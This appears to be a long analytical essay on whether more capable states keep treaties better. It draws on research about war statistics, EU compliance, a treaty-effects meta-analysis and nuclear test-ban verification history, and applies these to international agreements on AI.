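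In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes the harm that capable states have done to their own people. He argues that governments make society "legible" by simplifying it. They impose fixed surnames, standard measures, land registers and straight streets so that officials can tax, draft or vaccinate people in villages they have never visited. Officials can then mistake the simplified picture for the real place. In the 1970s, for example, Tanzania moved at least five million people into planned villages, often on sites that fit the planners' maps but were less suitable for farming, and food production suffered.

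Scott thought that legibility led to the worst disasters only when combined with planners who had excessive faith in scientific design, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. One of his examples is a map that Amsterdam's statistical office made in 1941, under German occupation, with a dot for every ten Jewish residents. The occupiers used such information for deportations. Scott pointed out that another government could have used the same map to bring those residents food.

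### Capacity for better conduct

The best evidence that capable states reduce violence comes from inside their borders. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that homicide in western Europe fell from roughly 30 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to between 1 and 2 in the twentieth century. Medieval population figures are rough, and modern surgeons save many victims who would once have died, but these two factors are unlikely to account for such a large decline. The decline came as rulers suppressed private feuds and courts took over the punishment of killers.

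Dincecco and Wang cite an even larger contrast from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He found that societies without states averaged more than 500 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, compared with about 10 homicides per 100,000 in the United States during the violent 1970s and 1980s. The comparison understates the violence of states, because a homicide rate leaves out the people they kill in wars.

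Smallpox eradication is a better precedent for a treaty, because governments had to work together. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed the global campaign and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States paid for much of the work in western and central Africa. When the World Health Organization stepped up the campaign in 1967, smallpox was still killing an estimated two million people a year. Vaccinating entire populations had not been enough in some countries, so health workers began searching for outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each case. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977.

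The campaign to eradicate smallpox depended on finding cases quickly, so it is an example of better monitoring producing a better shared outcome. It also succeeded in countries with weak governments, because foreign experts and supplies made up for what those governments lacked. A shared AI tool might help a small foreign ministry in the same way. But no government gained anything by letting smallpox spread among its own people, so nobody needed to deter cheating. The Soviet Union did, however, secretly develop the virus as a weapon.

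Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) uses the fall in homicide and many other trends to argue that almost every kind of violence has declined over the long run. His first explanation is the state's monopoly on force, but he also credits trade, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy for strangers and the spread of reason. Even if he is right about the decline, state capacity explains only part of it, and a state's monopoly on force does not extend to other states.

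### Has war between states become rarer?

Pinker measures the severity of wars by deaths relative to the world population at the time. The Second World War killed more people than any earlier conflict, but it ranks ninth on his list by this measure. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, to which he attributes 36 million deaths, ranks first. He also points to the "long peace" after 1945. The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War.

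Clauset (2019) points out in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* that dividing war deaths by the world's population nearly always makes violence appear to decline, because the population has grown so fast. The adjustment also assumes, in his example, that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. But a person who wants to know their own risk of dying in a war needs a rate per head. Old death tolls are also uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb give a middle estimate of 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion and say the true number could be a tenth of that. Historians long relied on a Chinese tax census that recorded far fewer people afterwards, but the rebellion may also have left the state with fewer officials to count them.

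Cirillo and Taleb compiled 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They included some mass killings by dictatorships, such as those under Stalin and Mao. A few enormous conflicts account for most of the deaths, so the average toll of past wars is a poor predictor of the next war's toll. They therefore used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models the largest events separately, and adapted it so that a war's deaths could not exceed the world's population. They estimate that the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the average in the records. They found no trend in the number of large wars over the last 500 years.

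In their data, conflicts that killed at least five million people began 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts arrive at random at that rate, the probability of a gap of at least 60 years is about 52%. On Pinker's scale, which adjusts for population, the average wait falls to 35 years and the probability to about 18%, so the calm looks more unusual but could still easily be luck. Cirillo and Taleb accordingly write that the data neither support nor refute a structural change. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb goes further and claims that the risk has not been decreasing, but the lack of a visible trend is not enough to establish that.

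Decades of peace have made people hopeful before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who in 1858 thought war was clearly in decline because Europe had recently had nearly forty years of peace.

Clauset used a shorter but more reliable record, the Correlates of War list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625.

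| Period | Large wars begun | Average years per large war |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 |

To test whether luck could explain the postwar calm, Clauset simulated histories in which the odds of a war being large never changed. He kept the year each war began and drew its size at random from those of the 95 real wars. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars. This test is generous to luck because the stretch could fall anywhere in the record. If large wars arrived at random at the average rate for the whole record, a 64-year period chosen in advance would have five or fewer about 15% of the time, still well above the 5% threshold below which researchers usually reject chance as an explanation.

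Clauset then asked how long the peace would have to last to count as a trend. If large wars continued at the slow postwar rate, it would take about 100 years from 2003 before the calm was longer than in 95% of his simulations. In an interview with Nautilus, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with more information, such as who fought and where, might shorten the wait. With no large wars at all after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ruled out that possibility.

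These results are weaker evidence against progress than they may seem. Large wars became about half as frequent after 1939, but it would take another century of data to test whether that decline was more than chance. Clauset says he can rule out only a dramatic change. Efforts to prevent war may have worked, even though there is not yet enough evidence to prove it.

In *Only the dead*, Braumoeller (2019) asked how willing states are to fight when they have the opportunity. Many countries created in the twentieth century are small and can reach few others, so counting wars per pair of countries would make the world look more peaceful even if states were just as willing to fight. He adjusted for these opportunities using records of wars and smaller uses of force over about two centuries, as National Geographic reported of his earlier work. He found no decline under any of his definitions of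 war, and according to Law & Liberty's review of the book, the rate at which states started international wars had risen. He told Popular Science that it would take another 70 to 75 years without a war on the scale of the world wars to be confident that the underlying rate had changed.

Other statisticians find a decline. A reply published by HumanProgress looked only at the largest wars relative to world population and tested for a change after 1950. It narrowly rejected the hypothesis of no change at the 5% level. Methods that search the data for a turning point also tend to identify 1950 rather than 1945. These findings make a real decline more plausible, although the HumanProgress result depends on the population adjustment that Clauset disputes.

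### Why the record cannot isolate capacity

Even if large wars did become rarer after 1950, greater state capability may not be the reason. States were raising more tax and keeping better records by then, but nuclear weapons had also made a war between great powers potentially suicidal. Trade expanded, alliances became more durable and more countries became democracies. There is no comparable history in which states became more capable without nuclear weapons, so the effect of capability is hard to separate from the effects of these other changes.

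Capacity also helped produce some of the other changes. Only a government with enough money, engineers and administrators could build nuclear weapons in the 1940s. If the fear of nuclear retaliation prevented a third world war, capacity helped keep the peace by making war more destructive, which is a poor model for an AI agreement. The effects of democracy are also hard to separate from those of capacity. Brambor and colleagues found that states gained information capacity as they extended the vote, though not as political competition increased. A country with good statistics may therefore be peaceful because more of its people can vote.

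If the long peace was luck, it is unclear why wars between states fit an unchanging pattern while population, technology and commerce changed so much. Clauset calls this a "profound mystery". State capacity may have little effect on war, or it may have large effects that cancel out, because it makes armies more destructive and diplomacy better informed. Clauset also suggests that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset the peace among European powers. A global count of wars cannot distinguish these explanations. Comparing how well states of different capacity keep the same treaty is a more direct test, because they have all made the same promise.

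The record is still good enough to reject the strong claim that greater capacity reliably makes states treat one another better. State capacity grew rapidly between 1900 and 1950, when tax collection roughly doubled as a share of GDP, but both world wars took place in the same half-century.

### Which comparison fits an agreement on AI?

The fall in homicide is the most impressive part of the record, but it happened under conditions least like those of a treaty. Police can arrest a killer who never agreed to the law, and a court can punish him whether or not his family accepts the verdict. Better records help because police and courts have the power to act on them, and nobody has that power over the United States or China.

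Relations between governments are more like those in the stateless societies that Dincecco and Wang describe. People there often keep the peace by showing they will take revenge. Marriage between clans helps too, because a woman with relatives on both sides has reason to stop a feud from spreading. These arrangements can work, but a single killing may start a long cycle of revenge. They can also hold back new technology, because one person's success may provoke envy and upset a fragile peace. Rival governments have similar reasons to fear each other's progress in AI.

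Enforcing an AI agreement within a country does resemble the domestic case. If the United States promised to limit training compute, it would have to make American companies comply, using inspectors, records and courts. A capable government can do this much better than a weak one, and AI tools could help it further. But that capability helps the agreement only if the government wants the limit to work, because the same inspectors could help it hide a secret project from its treaty partner.

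The right historical comparison for an agreement between governments depends on what they are promising. Warning each other about an escaped AI system, or keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, is closer to smallpox eradication, since both sides want the same result and mainly need information and help. A limit on the most capable military systems is closer to an arms race, because each side may gain by breaking it in secret. Braumoeller credits the peaceful periods that did occur to international orders, which are shared expectations about behaviour that let countries act together, as the European powers did after Napoleon's defeat. This is encouraging because it suggests that governments can keep the peace without a world police force, though they have to agree on the rules first.

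## Do more capable states keep their treaties?

Comparing how well governments keep the same treaty is a better test of capacity than counting wars, because they have all made the same promise. The comparison has to account for whether a state that breaks the promise was unable or unwilling to keep it. Suppose a small country agrees to declare every large data centre on its territory, and inspectors later find a dozen missing from its list. The ministry may have only four officials and no access to electricity records, or the minister may have left the sites off as a favour to their owner. An AI system that searched the electricity records would help a great deal in the first case, but not in the second, because the minister already knows where the sites are.

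### Management or enforcement?

In *On compliance* (1993) and later work, Chayes and Chayes made the classic case that states break treaties mainly because they are unable to keep them. They argued that states are generally inclined to comply because following an agreed rule saves officials from weighing every decision afresh, governments mostly sign treaties that suit their interests, and they feel some obligation once they have signed. They attributed most failures to ambiguous wording, a lack of means, or the time it takes to change a country's laws and industries.

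Each of these could affect an agreement on AI. Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI does not define a major operation, so the two armed forces could read it differently in good faith. A government might promise to report AI incidents without employing anyone who can tell an escaped system from an ordinary hack. A law restricting training runs might take years to pass, and by then developers might have changed how they train models.

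If Chayes and Chayes are right, the best response to a breach is usually to clarify the text, offer help and allow more time. Researchers call this view the management school. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs says its members consider formal enforcement provisions almost irrelevant, because few violations are deliberate. AI coordination tools would suit this approach well, because they could flag clauses that two governments are likely to interpret differently, draft the reports that an understaffed ministry owes, and warn a state that it is about to miss a deadline.

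The management school points out that states keep most of their treaties although they rarely punish one another for violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accept this description but reject the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They argue that compliance is often high because a treaty requires little more than states would have done without it. Arvia and Belmar, the two invented states, kept perfectly to a loose ceiling on training compute because neither had planned to exceed it. A strict ceiling would have given both a reason to cheat. The more a treaty requires, the more a state gains by breaking it, and the heavier the penalty must be to deter violations. Governments with no way to punish violations may therefore sign only undemanding treaties, and their good record of keeping them then makes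 punishment look unnecessary.

The results of a laboratory experiment on climate agreements largely fit this argument. Most participants joined an agreement and met their pledges, but they had pledged too little.

A treaty without formal penalties may still have informal ones. Some arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union contained no enforcement provisions, but each side expected the other to respond to a dramatic breach, and that expectation helped keep both in compliance. Counting only the penalties written into treaties therefore understates how much enforcement there is.

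An overall count of violations can't settle the dispute. Chayes and Chayes themselves held that nobody can verify how well states comply with international agreements in general. They treated "states generally comply" and "states cheat whenever it suits them" as competing assumptions that researchers bring to the evidence. It is easier to test whether efficient governments keep a given treaty better than inefficient ones, as they should if inability is the main cause of violations.

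The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a treaty on air pollution, does not fit that prediction, because countries with more political capacity did no better at complying. The treaty's language was clear, its parties did not disagree about what it meant, and they had enough time to meet their obligations. However, one treaty among relatively capable states is a limited test, because differences in capacity may matter less once every party has enough.

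### Power and efficiency in the European Union

The European Union offers a larger test. Its members share a body of law, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, takes formal action against those that break it. *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) uses records of more than 6,300 violations to examine why some members break EU law more often than others.

Börzel and colleagues found that the states with the best compliance records were small countries with efficient bureaucracies. Powerful states were the most likely to violate EU law, but those with efficient bureaucracies complied better. Britain, then still an EU member, complied much better than Italy, which had similar political power but a far less efficient bureaucracy. An efficient administration makes it easier to put a law into practice, while a powerful government can better withstand a quarrel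 with the Commission. They conclude that neither the management school nor the enforcement school is enough by itself to explain compliance.

AI could make a state more capable in two ways. A tool that helps officials carry out their work has much the same effect as making the bureaucracy more efficient. A tool that makes a state richer or militarily stronger adds to its power, and on the European evidence that could make the state less likely to comply. Some AI systems would do both.

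The data are incomplete because the Commission can only record the violations it discovers and chooses to pursue. Börzel (2001) warned that no data measured the actual level of non-compliance in the EU. She also found that four member states accounted for up to two-thirds of the recorded violations. Some of that difference between states could reflect where the Commission looked hardest. A skilled administration might also hide its breaches better, or settle them before they became formal cases, which would make its state look more compliant than it was.

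Even so, the EU shows that detecting violations can achieve little on its own. The Commission can take a state to the European Court of Justice, and can sue again if the state ignores the ruling. Börzel, Hofmann and Panke (2009) investigated why some governments back down early while others still do not comply after losing twice. By then everyone knows about the violation and a court has settled any argument over what the law means, so better monitoring would reveal nothing new.

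In a review of Börzel's book *Why Noncompliance?*, Finke contrasts EU members' very good record on internal market rules with their failures in more sensitive areas. Most members did not comply with the EU's scheme for resettling migrants, and eurozone countries broke the limits on public borrowing. The same governments, with the same officials, followed some rules and broke others, so a lack of administrative capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They did worse where compliance was politically difficult, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

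Börzel (2021), in *Why noncompliance*, attributes breaches of EU law to political controversy as well as power and administrative capacity. She also points out that governments that openly criticise the EU have complied better than those that support it. A government's enthusiasm for an agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether it will comply. One possible reason is that governments argue harder about a rule beforehand when they expect to be held to it.

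### Human rights need both the will and the means

Human rights treaties cover a much wider range of states than EU law, including many with weak administrations and some whose leaders order abuses themselves. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects rights including free speech, fair trials and freedom from torture. In two-stage regressions of compliance with the covenant, bureaucratic effectiveness stands out from other parts of state capacity. Countries with more effective bureaucracies comply better, both on civil and political rights and on protection from physical abuse. Some violations that look like defiance may therefore come from police forces and courts that a government does not fully control.

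Anaya Muñoz and Murdie argue in *The Will and the Way* that human rights improve when a state has both willingness and capacity, and that neither is sufficient alone. Let *w* be the probability that a government wants to comply, and *k* the probability that it can comply if it wants to. If compliance requires both, its probability is *w* × *k*, so an AI tool that raises *k* raises the probability of compliance in proportion to *w*.

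Suppose a small state has *w* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.5. A tool that raises *k* to 0.9 increases its chance of complying from 45% to 81%. If a great power has *w* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.95, even a tool that made it perfectly able to comply would only increase the chance from 28.5% to 30%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats *w* as fixed. But monitoring can raise *w* if the state wanted to comply but feared that its rival would cheat, or if the penalty for being caught is heavy enough to deter the state from cheating.

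Observers often cannot tell whether a state has a low *w* or a low *k*, and governments have a reason to hide the difference, since pleading a lack of staff is less embarrassing than admitting to breaking a promise. Capacity is also partly a choice. A government that doesn't care about a treaty can leave the responsible office unfunded, and the data will then show a weak bureaucracy and poor compliance, although the cause was a lack of will.

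One sign that a state is willing to keep its treaties is that it lets others check on it. According to OpenGlobalRights' *The will and the way*, more than 70% of countries have ratified six or more of the core human rights treaties, but only about 20% have accepted a similar number of the procedures for individual complaints and outside inquiries. A government gives up some independence when it accepts these procedures, so acceptance is better evidence of willingness than ratification.

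AI might help a willing government report on its compliance with a treaty at little cost. Creamer and Simmons studied the reports that parties to the Convention against Torture must submit to its monitoring committee. Governments with more institutional capacity were more likely to submit them, as were governments more committed to human rights and those whose neighbours reported. More democratic governments, especially new democracies, tended to write better reports. An AI system could gather statistics and draft the text for a ministry that would otherwise miss the deadline. That could be useful under the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which relies on the parties' own reports. But a government with something to hide could also use AI to submit a long report on time that reveals little.

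Trade agreements show a similar problem with capacity. Many regional trade agreements promise courts, procedures and market access that their members never put into practice. *Domestic Capacity and the Implementation Gap in Regional Trade Agreements* attributes the gap to weak rule of law and poor infrastructure at home. If a border post has no working computers, its staff will struggle to clear goods within a day as promised, even when both governments want the trade.

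### What 224 studies found about treaties

Keeping a treaty is worthwhile only if the treaty achieves something, so Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, examined whether treaties produced the results their designers wanted. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. They then combined results from 82 of these studies in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that covered 53 treaties. The paper describes the 82 as higher-quality. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that their results were detailed enough to combine.

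Hoffman and colleagues found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. They found no significant benefit from treaties in the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security). Some treaties were associated with harm. Countries that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse human rights ratings and more child labour afterwards, and no better health. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, by contrast, was associated with less child labour.

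Other research supports the result for trade. Across 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, the World Trade Organization's average effect on trade is positive and statistically significant, though the estimates depend heavily on researchers' methods.

The team also compared four features of treaty design. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* defines them: transparency mechanisms make parties share information, oversight mechanisms monitor them, complaint mechanisms rule on grievances, and enforcement mechanisms punish non-compliance. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of the four associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* gives financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body as examples of enforcement.

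This is discouraging for AI coordination tools, most of which would improve transparency, oversight or complaint mechanisms. But there is much less evidence on enforcement than the headline result suggests, as the number of treaties in each field shows.

| Field | Treaties studied | Treaties with enforcement mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

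Outside trade and finance, only two treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and both were environmental. If those two succeeded for another reason, such as a cheap technical solution, their success would still count as evidence for enforcement. None of the security treaties had an enforcement mechanism, so the study cannot show whether one would have helped. The security treaties were only some of the 28 in the bottom row, so they are a very small sample for judging arms control or a military agreement on AI.

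Poirier told Nautilus that trade treaties worked whether or not they had formal enforcement mechanisms. One explanation is shared interest, because exporters on both sides profit from lower tariffs and press their governments to keep them low. Another is that trade treaties are easy to enforce informally, since a country can respond to a raised tariff by raising one of its own. Either advantage would help an AI agreement, but a ban on one dangerous type of training run might have neither. Companies would lose business by obeying it, and if one country broke it, the other might have no suitable response short of starting a race.

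The result on transparency also needs care, because many monitoring arrangements in human rights treaties consist largely of reports that governments write about themselves. Their poor record is weak evidence about a satellite or an inspector with access to a data centre. In trade policy, *Quantitative evidence on transparency in regional trade agreements*, an OECD paper covering more than a hundred agreements, found that each additional transparency commitment was associated with an increase of more than 1% in trade between the members. Countries that already planned to trade more may have negotiated more of these commitments, which would exaggerate their effect. But information is plausibly more useful when both sides want the agreement to work. For example, a firm that can look up a foreign regulation can start exporting.

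### How far to trust the meta-analysis

Hoffman and colleagues published their methods in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. They planned from the start to compare treaties by policy field, enforcement mechanism and number of members, so they did not pick these comparisons for their striking results. They acknowledge, however, that research on the effects of treaties needs to be better and broader.

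To combine studies of tariffs, torture and pollution, the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If a trade treaty raises exports by 2%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, its Z-statistic is 5. If a disarmament treaty cuts weapons by 20%, with a standard error of 15 points, its Z-statistic is about 1.3. The disarmament effect is ten times as large but far less certain. Trade researchers usually have many years of figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while arms control researchers may have only a handful of states. Part of the contrast between fields could therefore come from the amount of data. A treaty with no statistically significant effect may still have achieved something.

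Selection is a more serious difficulty, because countries choose which treaties to join. According to *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen*, a treaty constrains states only if signatories would have complied less without signing, or if non-signatories would have complied more had they signed. If the only countries that sign are those that already intended to comply, the treaty screens them without changing what they do. Suppose 90% of the signatories of an AI testing agreement test their models, compared with 40% of other countries. If 85% of the signatories would have tested their models anyway, the agreement raised their testing rate by 5 percentage points, and comparing them with other countries would overstate the effect as 50 points.

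Selection can also make a good treaty look harmful. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that violations will have few consequences. If such governments were already becoming more repressive when they signed, researchers could mistakenly blame the treaty. According to Down To Earth, one study of the Convention against Torture found that signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that the treaty made torture more likely.

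In the team's review, treaties with fewer members tended to do better, and Poirier mentioned groups of fewer than about five countries. He suggested that small groups may be more like-minded or hold one another to account more easily. The review covered only treaties with more than two parties, so this finding may not apply to an agreement between the United States and China. Two countries negotiating alone are also not necessarily like-minded.

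Studies also found the largest benefits when they measured a treaty's effects from its signing. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman writes that the effects were much smaller when measured from ratification and absent when measured from entry into force. The team's explanation is that negotiations themselves change what officials and the public expect of a government. If so, a tool that replaced years of diplomacy with quick automated bargaining might remove the part of the process that produces the benefits. But states may also change their policies first and sign once compliance has become easy, which would produce the same pattern.

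### Can the leading AI powers comply, and do they want to?

AI tools should help most where a willing state lacks the means to keep its promise. Many smaller parties to a broad AI treaty could be in this position. A country might host data centres that foreign companies rent but have no specialists to check what runs in them. A shared monitoring system could give the country's regulator abilities that would otherwise take years to build, much as foreign experts and supplies helped countries with weak health services find smallpox cases.

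The United States and China both have large intelligence services, experienced regulators and many AI specialists, and each could inspect the laboratories on its own territory if it chose to. But the same capacity also makes it possible for them to violate a limit on the most advanced models. A country without advanced chips can't exceed a ceiling on training compute, whatever its government wants. Much of the evidence for the management school concerns duties that weak states struggle to carry out, such as passing a law or filing a report, but a ban on very large training runs mostly requires strong states to restrain themselves.

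The United States is reluctant to join treaties for reasons other than a lack of officials. It ranks near the bottom among countries for ratifying treaties on human rights and the environment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The council attributes this largely to fears for national sovereignty, the protection of American businesses and the wish to stay free to act on national security. An agreement that let foreign inspectors into American AI laboratories would raise all three objections. However, refusing to ratify a treaty is different from breaking one, and a government may stay out because it expects to have to comply. China's capacity is likewise weak evidence of which limits it would accept or keep to.

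Yet even these two governments lack some abilities that an agreement might require. Neither can easily show the other what its data centres are computing, so a government that complied might be unable to prove it. Neither can guarantee that an AI system will stay out of foreign networks if its developers do not know how to control it. Better verification and safety tools would help, as the management school would expect, but less so if a government had decided that a secret lead was worth more than the agreement.

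The same government may also be willing to keep one promise, such as helping to keep dangerous AI tools away from terrorists, but not another, such as a limit on training compute. Negotiators therefore need to find out how much the other side will accept. Offering an inspection tool early in the talks might help. If a government has blamed technical difficulties for its hesitation and then refuses a tool that solves them, its rival can infer that the government has another reason to hesitate. The refusal would not prove bad faith, though, because the government might intend to comply but fear that the tool would expose its secrets.

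## What did better monitoring do for earlier agreements?

The United States and the Soviet Union spent years blaming technical difficulties for their failure to ban all nuclear tests. By the late 1960s seismologists had solved most of those difficulties, but both countries went on testing underground for another two decades. Satellite monitoring helped more with the later limits on nuclear missiles, although governments soon found ways to build up their arsenals within those limits.

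### Three inspections or seven?

A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but a deep underground test leaves only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. When American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva in 1958 to design a monitoring system, they had data from a single underground nuclear test, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT).

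*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes what happened next. The experts recommended about 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year, and the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to all of them. New American tests then made the task look much harder. A US Air Force seismologist told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell apart from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the true number was about zero.

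Poor data also affected the proposed terms. In 1960 both sides were willing to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, though they disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. Seismologists convert magnitude to explosive yield using an equation fitted to past explosions, and the result depends heavily on the local rock.

| Source of the equation | Equation | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
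|---|---|---|
| American estimate around 1960 | *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y* | 19 kilotons |
| Later data from Nevada | *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | About 10 kilotons |
| Later data from the main Soviet site | *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | About 2.5 kilotons |

American experts thought that the limit would allow tests of up to about 19 kilotons. In practice, it would have allowed explosions about four times as large in Nevada as at the site the Soviet Union later used most. Better seismology would have revealed the imbalance and might have made the Soviet government less willing to accept the limit.

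The best-known dispute was over the number of inspections. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. In late 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept an American offer of two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had mentioned eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, notes that the two conversations in question had no interpreter. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections and the Soviet Union would accept two or three.

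Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. A simple calculation shows why science could not settle the matter. American data from 1962 suggested that 10 to 15 Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified each year. Suppose there were ten, one of which was a secret test, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited one. Three inspections would find the test 30% of the time, and seven would find it 70% of the time.

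In the repeated game described earlier, a 28% chance of detection was enough to deter a state with little to gain from cheating. Deterring a state with much more to gain required a 67% chance, even with a heavier penalty. An official who thought secret tests would help the Soviet Union only a little could therefore be satisfied with three inspections, while one who thought they would help it a great deal would want seven.

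The number of inspections may not have been the main obstacle. In April 1963 the West offered to spread about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year, according to a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. In July Khrushchev withdrew his own offer of two or three. He had long argued that more would amount to spying. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote that Americans thought promises to disarm were empty without controls, while the Soviet government thought controls without disarmament were espionage. President Kennedy also faced opposition at home, and Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have supported a complete ban even if the two leaders had agreed on a number.

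The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where each side could monitor the other's tests from outside its territory. It included no inspections. The signatories stopped testing in those places, which reduced fallout. But the US military chiefs had made their support conditional on an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week, and the treaty did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons.

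### Who decides when verification is good enough?

By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States wanted in 1963, even though governments had never built the network of 170 stations. A complete test ban did not follow within a few years, which suggests that detection was not the only obstacle. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) argues that evaluating cooperation is a political problem in its own right. Governments agree on verification when the most important people at home and abroad want the treaty and think that workable checks will not cost too much. People who don't want the treaty can use the remaining technical doubts to block it. Her history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban was not a priority for the United States, even if it could be satisfactorily verified.

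In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity, could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. An American expert panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. The United States planned to test the idea with a small explosion and expected to need a year and $3.2 million to prepare the cavity. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started building. Opponents of a test ban could cite Latter's figure, while supporters could reply that such a cavity was hard to dig and even harder to keep secret.

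The fears had some basis, which is consistent with Gallagher's explanation. Seismologists estimated that a 1961 American test in New Mexico had occurred about 130 kilometres underground, when its actual depth was about 350 metres. Under the inspection rules that the Soviet Union had proposed, the test would have counted as an earthquake. The Soviet Union had also prepared its largest series of tests while observing a voluntary pause, which it ended abruptly in 1961. But CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of American negotiations with rivals, lists domestic pressure to resume testing and the contest for public opinion, as well as technical uncertainty, among the problems in the talks.

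American officials later tried to define how much verification was enough. The arms negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. Secretary of State James Baker added that it should also reveal patterns of small violations, according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. This standard is more useful than perfect detection because it bases the quality of monitoring required on the harm a violation could do. But somebody still has to decide which violations are significant, and a treaty's opponents will usually treat smaller violations as significant than its supporters will.

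### Twenty years of preparation for a test ban

Scientists kept working on the problem while their governments disagreed. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts how two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided after a 1973 meeting that occasional conferences would achieve nothing. Their idea for a permanent working group led to the Group of Scientific Experts, which governments set up in 1976. The group brought together specialists from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and non-aligned countries to design a shared monitoring system.

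At first, analysts read each seismogram by eye and sent the measurements by telex. In a global trial in 1984, stations exchanged mostly these measurements. In a second trial in 1991, they also exchanged the much larger records of the seismic waves themselves, which experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed. A third trial, begun in 1995, tested a prototype of a single international data centre. Data flow grew from 3.1 megabytes a day in 1991 to 36 gigabytes a day now, more than 10,000 times as much.

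The group's work gave negotiators a tested design when talks on a complete ban began in 1994. Their mandate required them to take it into account. The treaty's monitoring system has 50 primary seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones, as well as networks that detect sound from explosions in the oceans and atmosphere and others that collect radioactive particles. The 50 primary stations alone can detect weaker events than the experts of 1960 expected all 170 stations in their plan to detect.

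Politics still determined the timing. China wanted to finish a series of tests and France wanted to keep its options open until its presidential election in May 1995, according to the Acronym Institute. The negotiating conference required consensus and failed to reach it in August 1996, so supporters took the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that the monitoring system could miss very small tests, and that the United States might need to test its own weapons to be sure they worked. Better monitoring could have answered only the first objection.

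*UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026) reported that 188 states had signed the nuclear test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it by August 2026. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 took place in the past three decades, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026).

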